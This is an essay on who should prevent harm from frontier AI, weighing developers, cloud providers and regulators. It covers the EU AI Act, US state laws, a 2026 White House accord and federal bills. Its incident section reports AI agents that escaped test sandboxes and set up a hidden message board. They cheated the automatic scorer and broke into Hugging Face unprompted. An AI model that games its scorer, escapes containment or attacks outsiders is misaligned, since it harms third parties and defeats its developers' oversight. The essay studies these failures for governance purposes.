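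According to Brooks, in *Remedial Responsibilities Beyond Nations*, Miller gives no connection automatic priority in such cases, says that "there is no algorithm", and relies on intuitions about their relative importance. This doesn't help a legislator settle a disagreement with an AI company's lawyers whose intuitions differ. In *Cosmopolitanism and Distributing Responsibilities*, Brooks also objects that Miller's theory may let states escape the duty to remedy suffering that they caused and are to blame for. A careless AI developer might similarly hope that more capable institutions will remedy the harm it causes.

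Wenar's principle usually gives a definite answer, but that answer is sometimes wrong. If hospitals could protect themselves against escaped agents for less than it would cost a developer to build a secure sandbox, the principle would seem to give the hospitals the duty. Wenar could reply that containing a danger at its source is generally cheaper than protecting every possible victim, as with guns. That is probably true of AI agents, but it makes the developer's duty depend on relative costs. If hospital defences became cheap enough, the developer could stop containing its agents, which is hard to accept if everyone has an unconditional duty not to cause harm.

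Many of these conflicts are easier to resolve when who acts and who pays are decided separately. Wenar makes an exception for compensation. If an archer carelessly shoots an arrow into a park and hits a stranger, whoever is standing next to the victim must stop the bleeding, and the archer owes compensation afterwards. In the nerve agent case, the cloud providers should delete the copies they host because they can do it quickly and cheaply, and the developer should reimburse them. Who acts depends mainly on capacity and cost, while who pays depends mainly on causation and benefit. This also partly answers Brooks, provided that someone can make the developer pay.

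Collins adds that heavy burdens weaken some grounds for a duty more than others. A person who is to blame for an injury may have to bear a heavy burden to put it right, while someone who merely happens to be able to help may be excused from a much lighter one. So a developer should have to spend more on containing its own agents than an outside evaluator should on catching them.

### Dividing the cost within a group

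When a company or state has a duty, its members usually bear the cost, through smaller dividends, for example, or higher taxes. Collins proposes to divide this cost in two steps:

1. Divide it among the grounds of the group's duty, in proportion to their strength.
2. Divide each part among the members, in proportion to how far that ground applies to each of them.

Her example is a group of five teenagers who do odd jobs. While they are moving a bookcase, one of them, Tim, is chatting and stumbles on the stairs, and the bookcase breaks a child's foot. If wrongdoing counts for twice as much as capacity, $600 of a $900 medical bill would be divided according to wrongdoing and $300 according to capacity. Tim would owe the whole $600. If all five could afford the same amount, they would split the $300 equally, so Tim would pay $660 in total and the others $60 each.

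Equal shares would be simpler, and the political philosopher Avia Pasternak defends them for people who act in solidarity. Collins objects that Dawn, who took great care on the stairs, has no reason to share Tim's risks. Tim would also have less reason to be careful if his friends had to bear the consequences of his mistakes.

Governments can approximate her rule with targeted taxes. Suppose a government has a duty to run a facility for testing AI models, which costs $90 million a year. Two-thirds of the duty arises because the government allows companies within its borders to create the risk, and one-third because it has the capacity. It could raise $60 million from developers in proportion to the risk each creates, and $30 million from companies in proportion to their revenue. A developer that creates half the risk and earns a tenth of the revenue would pay $30 million under the first tax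 and $3 million under the second. Measuring the risk would be the hard part. Training computation is easy to count but would be a crude substitute.

The rule is hard to apply when no member meets a ground. In 1979 an Air New Zealand plane hit Mount Erebus, killing 257 people, after poor organisation at the company put it on the wrong flight path. No individual seemed to be at fault. Collins argues that companies don't become disorganised by themselves, so somebody must have accepted bad advice or ignored a missing safeguard. The same is probably true of a developer whose test environment fails because each team thought another had checked it.

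Sometimes, however, everyone who did the wrong is dead. Collins imagines that Australia owes Aboriginal people $1 billion in reparations, with 50% of the duty based on wrongdoing, 30% on capacity and 20% on benefit. If no living Australian did the wrong, she drops that ground and rescales the others to 60% and 40%, so Australians pay $600 million according to their capacity and $400 million according to how much they have benefited. She permits this only if capacity and benefit alone could justify the full $1 billion. If they could justify only $500 million, the state should pay only that. A government might face the same calculation if it had to track down copies of a dangerous model whose developer had gone out of business.

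Collins accepts that people usually can't say one ground is exactly twice as important as another. Her percentages are most useful for making people state their assumptions. A company that objects to its share of a levy would have to say which ground it thinks is weighted too heavily, or why that ground doesn't apply to it.

### What AI experts think

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of AI risk, including dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and false information. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Of these experts, 214 completed all three rounds, which ran from September to November 2025. For 18 of the 24 risks, the experts' average estimate was at least a 10% chance of catastrophe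 within five years if governments and companies took no further precautions. A catastrophe meant, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

The experts also rated how responsible different groups were for addressing each risk, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues defined responsibility in terms of obligation (how far a group should lead efforts against the risk), capability (whether it has the skills and resources) and causal influence (how far it contributes to the harm). These correspond roughly to role, capacity and causing the risk.

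| Group | Median responsibility |
|---|---|
| Developers of general-purpose models | 4–5 for nearly all risks |
| Governments, regulators and standards bodies | 4–5 for most risks |
| Affected people, such as consumers and employees | 2–3 for most risks |

The result is less clear for infrastructure providers, which supply computing power or data. Saeri and colleagues describe these providers' responsibility as comparatively low, but elsewhere include them among groups with moderate to high responsibility for many risks. The experts did agree that these providers were among the least vulnerable.

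The study is good evidence that people who work on AI risk expect developers and governments to do most of the work of preventing harm. Their opinions also deserve some weight on factual questions, such as whether a user could prevent a model from helping with a cyberattack. But the study can't show what anyone ought to do. Saeri and colleagues note that disagreements about responsibility were largely about values. For example, experts differed over whether distant causes should count as much as immediate ones, and more data would not settle that question.

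The ratings are also hard to interpret because each one combined obligation, capability and causal influence, so a 3 could mean great capability with little obligation, or the reverse. The ratings didn't have to add up to a fixed total, so an expert could call both developers and governments primarily responsible for the same risk without indicating who should act first. Some experts had nominated themselves, and 79% came from Europe or North America. They answered before the sandbox escapes of July 2026, which might have changed some minds about containment.

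### Keeping AI agents inside a test environment

Suppose a developer runs its own test of how well a new agent can hack, with the safeguards off, on machines rented from a cloud provider in California. The candidates for keeping the agent contained are the developer, the cloud provider, CAISI and California's Office of Emergency Services. The scores below are rough judgments of how strongly each ground favours each candidate, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (strongly).

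| Ground | Developer | Cloud provider | CAISI | State office |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causing the risk | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Capacity | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Benefit | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Authority or role | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Lowest cost of prevention | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The developer chose to run the test, knows the agent best and can stop it at any time. The cloud provider can disconnect the machines, but it may struggle to distinguish an escape attempt from a customer's ordinary traffic. CAISI has expertise in testing but no control over these machines and no power to give orders. The state office has a legal role in receiving incident reports, but these will arrive only after the agent has escaped.

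The developer has the highest score in every row, so, as with the sister on the mountain, nobody has to decide how much each ground should count. The cloud provider comes second in every row, which suggests that the experts' relatively low rating of infrastructure providers is a poor guide to this task. That category also included companies that supply only data, which could do nothing to stop an escape.

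A different test could change the scores. If CAISI ran the agent on its own machines, CAISI would control the network connection and could most easily keep it closed. If an outside partner ran the test, as in the Anthropic incidents, the grounds would be split between two companies, each of which might assume the other had checked the connection. A rule like the one for trailing drivers would help: whoever operates the test environment must keep the agent inside it. Everyone would then know before the test began whose job it was. The developer would still have a duty not to hand over a dangerous agent if it had reason to think the environment was insecure.

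The choice also depends on what the duty is. Collins argues that Australia might be the country most able to help Myanmar's persecuted Rohingya minority, while Myanmar would still be best placed to repair its own relationship with them. Similarly, keeping an agent inside a sandbox is a different task from judging whether the sandbox is secure enough to use. The developer knows most about both, but it also wants the test to go ahead, so CAISI has a much stronger claim to judge the sandbox's security than to run it. The state office is poorly suited to either task. It would be more useful for warning hospitals and power companies after an escape, because it already plans for disasters.

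## Primary responsibility: the case for and against the developer

A developer that tests its own agent on machines it controls is by every criterion the best candidate to keep that agent contained. Developers are also strong candidates for much of the other work of prevention. But they profit from moving fast, and they mostly decide for themselves whether they have been careful enough.

### What primary responsibility means

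Primary responsibility is an institution's duty to act first and directly to prevent a harm. Acting first means acting before anyone gives an order, and acting directly means dealing with the hazard itself instead of checking on somebody else who deals with it. A restaurant, for example, has primary responsibility for the safety of its food. If the refrigerator breaks down a few days after a health inspector approves the kitchen, the cook must throw the chicken away without waiting for the inspector to return or for a customer to fall ill.

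The inspector has a duty too. If the refrigerator was already failing on Monday and she didn't open it, she did her job badly. But her mistake doesn't make the restaurant less responsible for serving bad chicken, because the two duties are not shares of a fixed total.

Nuclear law follows the same principle. The 1994 Convention on Nuclear Safety requires each member state to have a regulator, but also to ensure that "prime responsibility" for an installation's safety rests with the licence holder. European Union law adds that the licence holder can't delegate this responsibility. An operator whose reactor leaks therefore can't excuse itself by showing that inspectors approved the faulty valve. If approval were an excuse, operators would have little reason to look for faults inspectors had missed, or to report any they found.

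The comparison with AI has limits. A nuclear operator needs a licence before it starts, which the regulator can withdraw, whereas an American developer needs no licence to train a frontier model. The nuclear licence holder is also usually the company that runs the plant, not the firm that designed the reactor. AI developers normally do both jobs, testing their models themselves and running them on their own services. But if a developer publishes a model's weights, the nuclear rule would give the people who download and run the model primary responsibility for what their copies do. The developer would still be responsible for the decision to publish.

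### The case for the developer

Only the developer of a dangerous model can change how it tends to behave, though other institutions can build barriers around it. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's account of the July break-in, describes a training run in which the company's agents cheated on their tasks more and more often, in increasingly elaborate ways, and the training then reinforced the cheating. A cloud provider that noticed this could have disconnected the machines, but it couldn't have changed what the training rewarded.

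Developers can also know the most about their models. They can read a model's chain of thought, the written reasoning it produces as it works, and they have the results of earlier tests. The evaluation that led to the break-in contained 898 hacking tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever answered correctly. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with one another during the incident, so seemingly impossible tasks were probably a major cause of it. Only OpenAI had the records that could have revealed this danger beforehand.

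Timing is another reason to give developers primary responsibility. They have to limit dangerous capabilities during training, when no customer, hospital or foreign government has encountered the model or perhaps even knows that it exists. The model behind most of the July attack was an internal one that OpenAI never intended to release, so a regulator that examined only products on the market would have missed it.

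But a developer may not know what its models are doing, even when it could find out. OpenAI was not aware that its agents were hacking Hugging Face, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). If ignorance were an excuse, a developer could reduce its responsibility by monitoring less. Primary responsibility must therefore include a duty to find out what its models are doing.

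The case for giving the developer primary responsibility is weaker for tasks that arise after a model's release. A DNA synthesis company can screen orders for dangerous sequences, and hospitals can treat people who fall ill, without knowing which model was involved. So the developer is primarily responsible for limiting its models' capabilities, containing and securing them, and monitoring its own service, but not for all of prevention.

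### The White House accord of September 29, 2026

The leading American developers accept this responsibility, at least in words. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. (That day, Trump ordered federal agencies to call artificial intelligence "super intelligence.") Anthropic's Dario Amodei, OpenAI's Greg Brockman, Google's Sundar Pichai, xAI's Elon Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg signed for the developers, and Jensen Huang signed for the chipmaker Nvidia. Infosecurity Magazine reported that Trump published the accord on his social media site as one page of text and one of signatures.

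The text bears the title "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". In the passages that appear in The Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the signatories declare that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". They then describe four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment (how far it acts as its developer intends) during training and deployment, with particular attention to cyber, biological and chemical dangers. The controls must also prevent models from hacking or entering technical systems in unintended ways.
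2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from the people who run the controls and from the internal and external auditors, and ensures that the company fixes what they find.

The principle resembles only half of the nuclear rule. The nuclear treaty also obliges the state to ensure that the licence holder meets its responsibility, but Trump's signature on the accord creates no such obligation for the US government.

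The accord doesn't legally bind the companies either, although state laws impose some binding duties. The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) notes that the accord states no consequences for companies that ignore it. Connor Martin, who used to negotiate binding security agreements with companies at the US Treasury, criticises its wording in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin calls such words unfalsifiable. This is slightly too harsh, because the signatories end by saying that their companies are "committed to doing this".

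Trump called the accord "morally binding". A public promise has some moral weight, but these companies already had a duty not to let their models cause a catastrophe. The main effect of the promise is that a signatory that runs an unmonitored test can no longer claim it didn't know monitoring was its job. The companies were already taking some of the steps in the accord, or had promised them before, according to WSVN's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*.

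Earlier promises of this kind have a poor record. Many of the same companies made similar voluntary commitments to President Biden in 2023 (Sanger, 2026, *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*). Ben Buchanan, who helped write them, told Sanger that officials recognised even then that pledges alone would not be enough. By the time of the accord, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed tests in which their models got out of the test environment.

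On December 3, 2026, administration officials and the six companies set dates for some of the steps, according to CNA (2026).

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for introducing internal controls |
| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for the controls in place, and "aim" for the independent board committee to have met to review compliance |

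The dates partly answer Martin's complaint, since it will be easy to tell in January whether a company has hired an auditor. It will be harder to tell whether the auditor has demanding standards to check against. Kumari notes in *US AI accord* that the accord establishes no common auditor or single testing method. Nautilus' *"Morally Binding" AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes AI governance expert Luiza Jarovsky's criticism that the accord leaves "alignment" and "robust internal controls" undefined. A company could therefore meet every deadline with weak controls.

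Londono (2026) is more hopeful. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, he sees the accord as a path towards a standard for self-regulation. Whether it leads to one will depend on what the companies agree at the regular meetings they have promised to hold.

### Dividing the duty inside a company

A company fulfils its duty only if specific people in it are responsible for specific parts. Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define who is responsible for managing the gravest risks at every level of the organisation, and must give those people enough staff, money, information and computing power. According to the blogger thezvi, in *The Week in AI Governance*, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI committed to the Code.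 xAI signed only the safety chapter, which includes these requirements, and Meta refused to sign.

The Code separates four responsibilities: owning a risk, monitoring the risk's owners, providing assurance that the arrangements work, and overseeing the other three. These match the accord's layers fairly well. The table applies both frameworks to a company testing how well its agents can hack.

| Part of the duty | Layer of the accord | Possible arrangement for a hacking test |
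|---|---|---|
| Owning the risk | Internal controls | The head of the evaluation keeps the agents contained and stops the run if they escape |
| Monitoring and support | Internal team | Security staff outside the evaluation confirm that the monitoring is on |
| Assurance | External auditor | The auditor assesses whether the monitoring would catch an escape |
| Oversight | Board committee | Directors read the auditor's report and make managers fix the faults |

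Each risk should have only one owner, because if several teams share it, each may assume that another is watching. Someone else should check the owner's work, since the head of an evaluation wants her results and may dismiss a warning. The checker should also be able to reach the board without going through the owner.

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a group of senior safety staff reviewed the evidence about a model and recommended what to do. The company's leaders made the decision and could reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw them. The framework generally required safeguards before deployment for models with "High" capabilities, and required them during development as well only at the "Critical" level. This design was reasonable if the main danger was a customer misusing a released model, but the agents that attacked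 Hugging Face escaped during an internal test.

### The Hugging Face incident

In May and June 2026, OpenAI began training several research models. Many of the experiments gave the agents no internet access and no means of communicating, but the agents found ways to get online and contact each other. An internal team noticed some of this in late May. In early July, the agents' activity took down an internal service, and the security team repaired it. The leaders handling the outage didn't know that the agents had been using the service as a message board, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity evaluations.

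By July 8 the agents were in contact again. Over the following days they broke into Hugging Face, where they obtained a limited amount of private data, and then gained control of part of OpenAI's own research network. A security alert led OpenAI staff to the agents on July 19, three days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed the intrusion.

The first warning signs appeared inside OpenAI about six weeks before the break-in, and no outsider could have seen them. This supports the claim that a developer can act earliest, but OpenAI seems to have failed more in organisation than in ability. The people who saw the signs weren't the people who decided whether the evaluations should continue, and nobody seems to have had the job of connecting the two groups. OpenAI was also already monitoring the chain of thought in many of its training runs, but not in these evaluations. It estimates that its current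 monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face.

OpenAI asked METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to study how the agents had behaved. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is based on six days of work by three investigators on site at OpenAI. One of them, Greenblatt (2026), summarises the findings in a post with the same title. About 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes used the message board to help one another cheat on the evaluation, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. No human had told them to attack anyone outside, and a few agents declined to take part because they considered it unethical.

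After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the weights of the model mainly responsible. It also paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which models learn from rewards, on the latest models it planned to release. In late August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. The company now requires chain-of-thought monitoring whenever it uses tools to train or evaluate a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved in the attack.

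OpenAI is also writing clearer rules on when staff must escalate a concern, which teams must respond, and who can stop a run or approve its restart. After the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. This puts the burden of proof on whoever wants the run to continue, which seems right because a short delay does far less harm than another break-in.

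These repairs were still incomplete in late August. Some research was slowly resuming under the new controls, but other work had to wait for further upgrades. OpenAI eventually wants a monitoring system that can automatically shut down a run in severe cases.

### Whether competition punishes care

OpenAI says its response to the incident came "at significant cost and delays to frontier research". Martin argues that a company has a business reason to move resources from capability to safety only if the next dollar spent on safety earns as much as one spent on capability. Developers also have little money to spare. Martin cites a report that Anthropic made an operating loss of $8 billion in 2025 on revenue of $4.6 billion.

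A developer can have much less to gain from preventing a catastrophe than society does. Suppose delaying a model for extra testing costs its developer $500 million and lowers the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe from 2% to 1%. The delay prevents an expected loss of $1 billion, so it is worthwhile for society. But if the developer would go bankrupt after losing $10 billion, its expected saving is only $100 million, and a company that cared only about profit would skip the tests. The delay would cost the developer even more if a rival could win its customers in the meantime.

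Something similar may have happened before the July break-in. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* summarises a New York Times report based on company emails. According to that report, OpenAI's executives called for faster testing of models, the testing went ahead without adequate security checks, and staff concerns about security went unheeded.

Huang denies that innovation and safety conflict. In the long run he may be right, since few customers want software that breaks into other companies. Developers also sometimes choose caution. In late September, OpenAI announced that it would not release a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of safety concerns. But the company was then under intense public scrutiny, and a developer without that scrutiny may be less willing to withhold a model.

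None of this shows that someone other than the developer should have primary responsibility. A government agency can't adjust a model's training from day to day, and a rival's carelessness doesn't excuse a developer's own. But a duty that each company holds separately is unreliable when careful companies lose business to careless ones. A rule that binds all of them would reduce that disadvantage.

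Amodei called for such a rule in mid-September, proposing that the government regulate every American frontier developer and require outside audits and embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and Musk said they agreed. The accord their companies signed about two weeks later contained no binding rule, and Gary Marcus, a longstanding critic of the industry, noted that it didn't mention slowing development.

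### Whether outside checks stop companies judging their own case

Even without competitors, a developer would have a conflict of interest in deciding whether its own precautions were good enough. Sanger points out that drug companies are not allowed to approve their own medicines and that Boeing is not allowed to certify its own aircraft. Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor quoted in Nautilus, complains that the accord lets AI companies define safety on their own terms. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*, similarly objects that the companies remain free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight.

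Even honest engineers who overlooked a weakness when they built a sandbox may well overlook it again when they test it. OpenAI had tested and validated the sandbox from which its agents escaped.

The natural reply is that the developer should do the work and an outsider should judge it, as in the accord's third layer. METR's investigation is a useful test of this arrangement. METR took no payment from OpenAI, and it states in its report that, except where noted, OpenAI redacted nothing important to the conclusions. The findings were unflattering to the company.

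But OpenAI limited the investigation to July 7–13, although the agents had been using unauthorised message boards since May and didn't gain full control of the research cluster until July 19. The agreement also left out the subjects on which a company is most likely to judge itself too favourably: how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how good its own investigation was, and whether its planned repairs would be effective.

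Readers debated these limits in a forum discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*. One argued against calling the report independent, because the investigators' access to future incidents depends on OpenAI's goodwill. The same reader wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates American air crashes. Another pointed out that OpenAI had twice invited the team back when its first visit produced too little data. Both points seem fair, since OpenAI was more generous than it had to be but still decided what the investigators could examine.

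About a month before its report came out, METR urged AI companies to log such incidents systematically and have the most serious ones investigated in depth, ideally by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

An auditor under the accord may have no more freedom than METR had. The company hires the auditor, sets the standards for its own controls and receives the findings through a committee of its board. The auditor can tell the directors that the monitoring is inadequate, but the accord doesn't empower it to stop a run or require it to inform the government. Outside checks therefore answer the objection only if someone other than the developer decides what to examine and can act on the results. They also do little about competition unless every developer has to undergo them, which a voluntary accord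 can't guarantee.

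## Oversight responsibility: what governments are assigned to do

Oversight responsibility is the duty to set requirements for the institution with primary responsibility, check whether it meets them, and stop it if necessary. Unlike a voluntary accord, a government can require every developer within its jurisdiction to undergo checks that somebody else designs.

A city's building department performs all three functions. It adopts a code for electrical wiring, inspects new buildings, and keeps a building closed until the owner has repaired dangerous wiring. Without a code, inspectors could only offer opinions. The city would have to rely on the electrician's word if it had no inspectors, and if it couldn't keep a building closed, families could move in even after an inspector had reported dangerous wiring.

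The three functions can be divided among several bodies, as long as each function is assigned to one of them. In December 2026, this is roughly the case for frontier AI only in the European Union.

| Jurisdiction | Sets safety standards | Checks compliance | Can forbid or restrict a model |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | Legislators and the Commission, with much left to developers | The Commission's AI Office | The Commission, but only on the European market |
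| California and New York | Nobody; large developers write their own | State offices receive reports, but don't test models | Nobody |
| Illinois | Nobody; large developers write their own | Auditors hired by developers, from 2028 | Nobody |
| US federal government | Nobody; the NSA only decides which models need review | Federal agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody under an AI statute; the Commerce Department has used export controls |
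| Britain | Nobody | AISI, if the developer agrees | Nobody |

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". It presumes that a model carries such a risk if training it took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in the American state laws. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that level. It must also assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, protect the model against theft and attack, and evaluate it, partly by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour.

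The Act doesn't specify how much testing is enough. The Code of Practice adds some specific requirements, such as reporting a serious disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five. But even in Europe, each developer that signs the Code defines its own risk tiers and decides which risks it will accept, subject to the Commission's judgment of whether its reasons are good enough.

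These duties took effect in August 2025, a year before the Commission could enforce them. Since August 2, 2026, it can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through experts, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or recall a model. The Next Web reported that month that fines can reach 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers don't need the Commission's approval to release a model, so the Commission uses its power to forbid only once officials know that something is wrong.

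It is unclear whether these powers extend to a developer's own laboratory. The Next Web reported that by mid-October the Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies, perhaps that month.

Some lawyers argue that the Act doesn't cover the tests in which the two companies' agents hacked outsiders. The Act exempts research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market, and its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research or prototyping before that point. The internal model behind most of the July attack on Hugging Face seems to fit the exemption well.

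The exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions", which the Act defines as a trial of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory. The Commission could argue that this exclusion applies because the agents acted in the real world, but an escape fits the definition poorly. It would have a better argument if the company already sold the model, because the provider must then manage the model's risks over its whole lifecycle, and running it without safeguards in an insecure sandbox could breach that duty. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took part in the July attack, so the Commission's case may depend largely on whether OpenAI had placed it on the European market by then.

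If the lawyers are right about prototypes, nobody in the EU oversees the most dangerous kind of internal test. Legislators presumably exempted research because they thought a model in a laboratory couldn't hurt people outside it. That assumption was reasonable for chatbots but is a poor one for agents that can connect to the internet on their own.

### California, New York and Illinois

California regulates some of what happens inside AI companies. Under Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, a large developer must regularly send the Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from its own internal use of models, by default every three months. It must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report on each new model before or when releasing it. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if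 there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

Nobody in the state government decides whether a framework is good enough. A developer breaks the law if it falls short of the precautions its framework promises, but it breaks no rule by running a risky test that the framework permits. This rewards companies for promising little. Publication offsets the problem somewhat, since journalists and rivals can read a weak framework and criticize it, but criticism doesn't oblige a company to change anything.

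New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers must register with the new office in the Department of Financial Services and report any critical safety incident to it within 72 hours. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The version that New York's legislature passed in 2025 would also have barred developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Negotiations with the governor removed that ban, which was the closest any of the three states had come to a power to forbid deployment.

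Senate Bill 315 in Illinois takes effect on the same day and also requires published frameworks and incident reports, which go to the state's Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. Its annual audits are the closest equivalent to a building inspection, although the developer chooses and pays the auditor.

All three states also depend on developers to recognise a reportable incident. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* observes that, unlike a federal draft from June 2026, the state laws require actual harm, such as a death or injury, for an event to count as a critical safety incident. A reporting duty that starts only after someone is hurt misses the most useful warnings. The July break-in injured nobody, but California also counts cases where a model deceives its developer to get around controls, unless the developer designed the test to provoke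 this. A lawyer could therefore argue either way about whether OpenAI had to report the break-in.

The state model has nonetheless spread. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes an emerging consensus, in America and abroad, that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects how California implements its law to affect AI governance across the United States and beyond. The state's emergency office could therefore set the working standard elsewhere for what a useful risk summary contains, even though no legislature voted on that standard.

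### The executive order of June 2, 2026

President Trump's main order on frontier models, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), divides federal work among several agencies. The National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers foreign intelligence and protects classified networks, has the most important role. Its director decides which models are "covered frontier models", using a classified process for measuring how well they can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA also designs the review process for these models with the Treasury and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which defends civilian government networks.

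CISA must also issue directives on cyber defence, but these bind federal agencies, not AI developers. The Treasury leads the software-flaw clearinghouse that became Gold Eagle. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) houses CAISI but has only a consulting role in reviewing models, through the Commerce Department.

Under the order, a developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. Earlier drafts reportedly allowed 90 days, according to a law firm's analysis on Mondaq, and the cut was a compromise between officials worried about security and officials opposed to regulation. This part of the order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. The order provides for review of cyber capabilities only, so it assigns nobody to judge whether a model could help someone make a pathogen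 or could evade its developer's control.

In practice the review seems less voluntary than the text suggests. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, wrote in August that the review had run informally for eight weeks, with no published criteria or fixed timetable. She thought AI companies probably complied because resisting would hurt them more. CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) that the White House finished its framework in August but had not published it by September. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

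Federal officials can apparently delay or prevent a release, but no AI statute assigns them this power or specifies when to use it. A developer can't check beforehand whether its model will need review, and the public can't tell whether officials let a dangerous one through. De Mooy points to export controls as a better precedent, since for decades they have used public thresholds, such as encryption key length, while the government kept its assessment methods secret.

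In Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security*, a columnist argues that the secrecy hides very little, because nobody yet knows how to certify a model as safe. That may be true, but it doesn't justify withholding the threshold or the timetable. There is reason to withhold the test questions, since a developer that knew them could train its model to pass.

The administration has since added a task force to coordinate this work. CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"* reports that the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, heads it and that its other leaders come from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the federal personnel office. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes one of them, Scott Kupor, as saying that officials would not "sit around and wait for the companies to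 tell us they've done their work". He suggested that outside auditors report to company boards while the government keeps the ability to verify their findings. The task force can recommend this, but requiring it of every developer would probably take a new law.

### Testing without regulatory powers in Britain

AISI does only part of the checking. It tests models with developers' cooperation, including some unreleased ones, and reports its findings to the developers and the British government. In a 2024 description of its approach, it called this work a secondary check and said it did not aim to declare systems safe. No British body sets binding safety standards for frontier models or can forbid a model because AISI considers it dangerous.

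This arrangement has some advantages. Engineers may speak more freely to a tester who can't fine their employer, and AISI can change its methods without waiting for Parliament. An adviser with good evidence can also be very persuasive while companies want its help. But the arrangement depends on companies continuing to want that help. A developer in a hurry can withhold a model from testing, or accept the findings and release the model anyway, and the developers most likely to do so are those that most need checking.

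### Three federal bills

Members of the US Congress have made three proposals to fill the gaps at the federal level, none of which was law as of December 4, 2026. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) explains that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. The proposals differ on who would do this work.

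| Bill | Sets safety standards | Tests models | Approves release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, as revised in November | No binding federal standards | Private verifiers | Nobody in advance |
| MONITOR Act | Commerce Department, as licensing authority | Private verifiers | Commerce Department, for every covered model |
| SAFE AI Act | Commerce Department | Government evaluators inside companies | No routine approval, but the Commerce Secretary can block a release |

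The FRONTIER Act leaves the most to private bodies. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the July version, in which an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organisations, private firms that assess whether a developer's precautions are adequate. Every developer with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to retain one and give it access to unredacted records at any time. Each violation would cost up to $1 million a day.

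Under that version, verifiers judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the precautions taken. This is a weak test, because it allows risks that few regulators of aircraft or reactors would accept. For example, a model with benefits worth $500 billion and a 1% chance of killing a million people would pass if officials valued a life at $10 million, since the expected loss would be $100 billion. The developer and its customers would receive much of the benefit, while many of the people killed might never have used the model.

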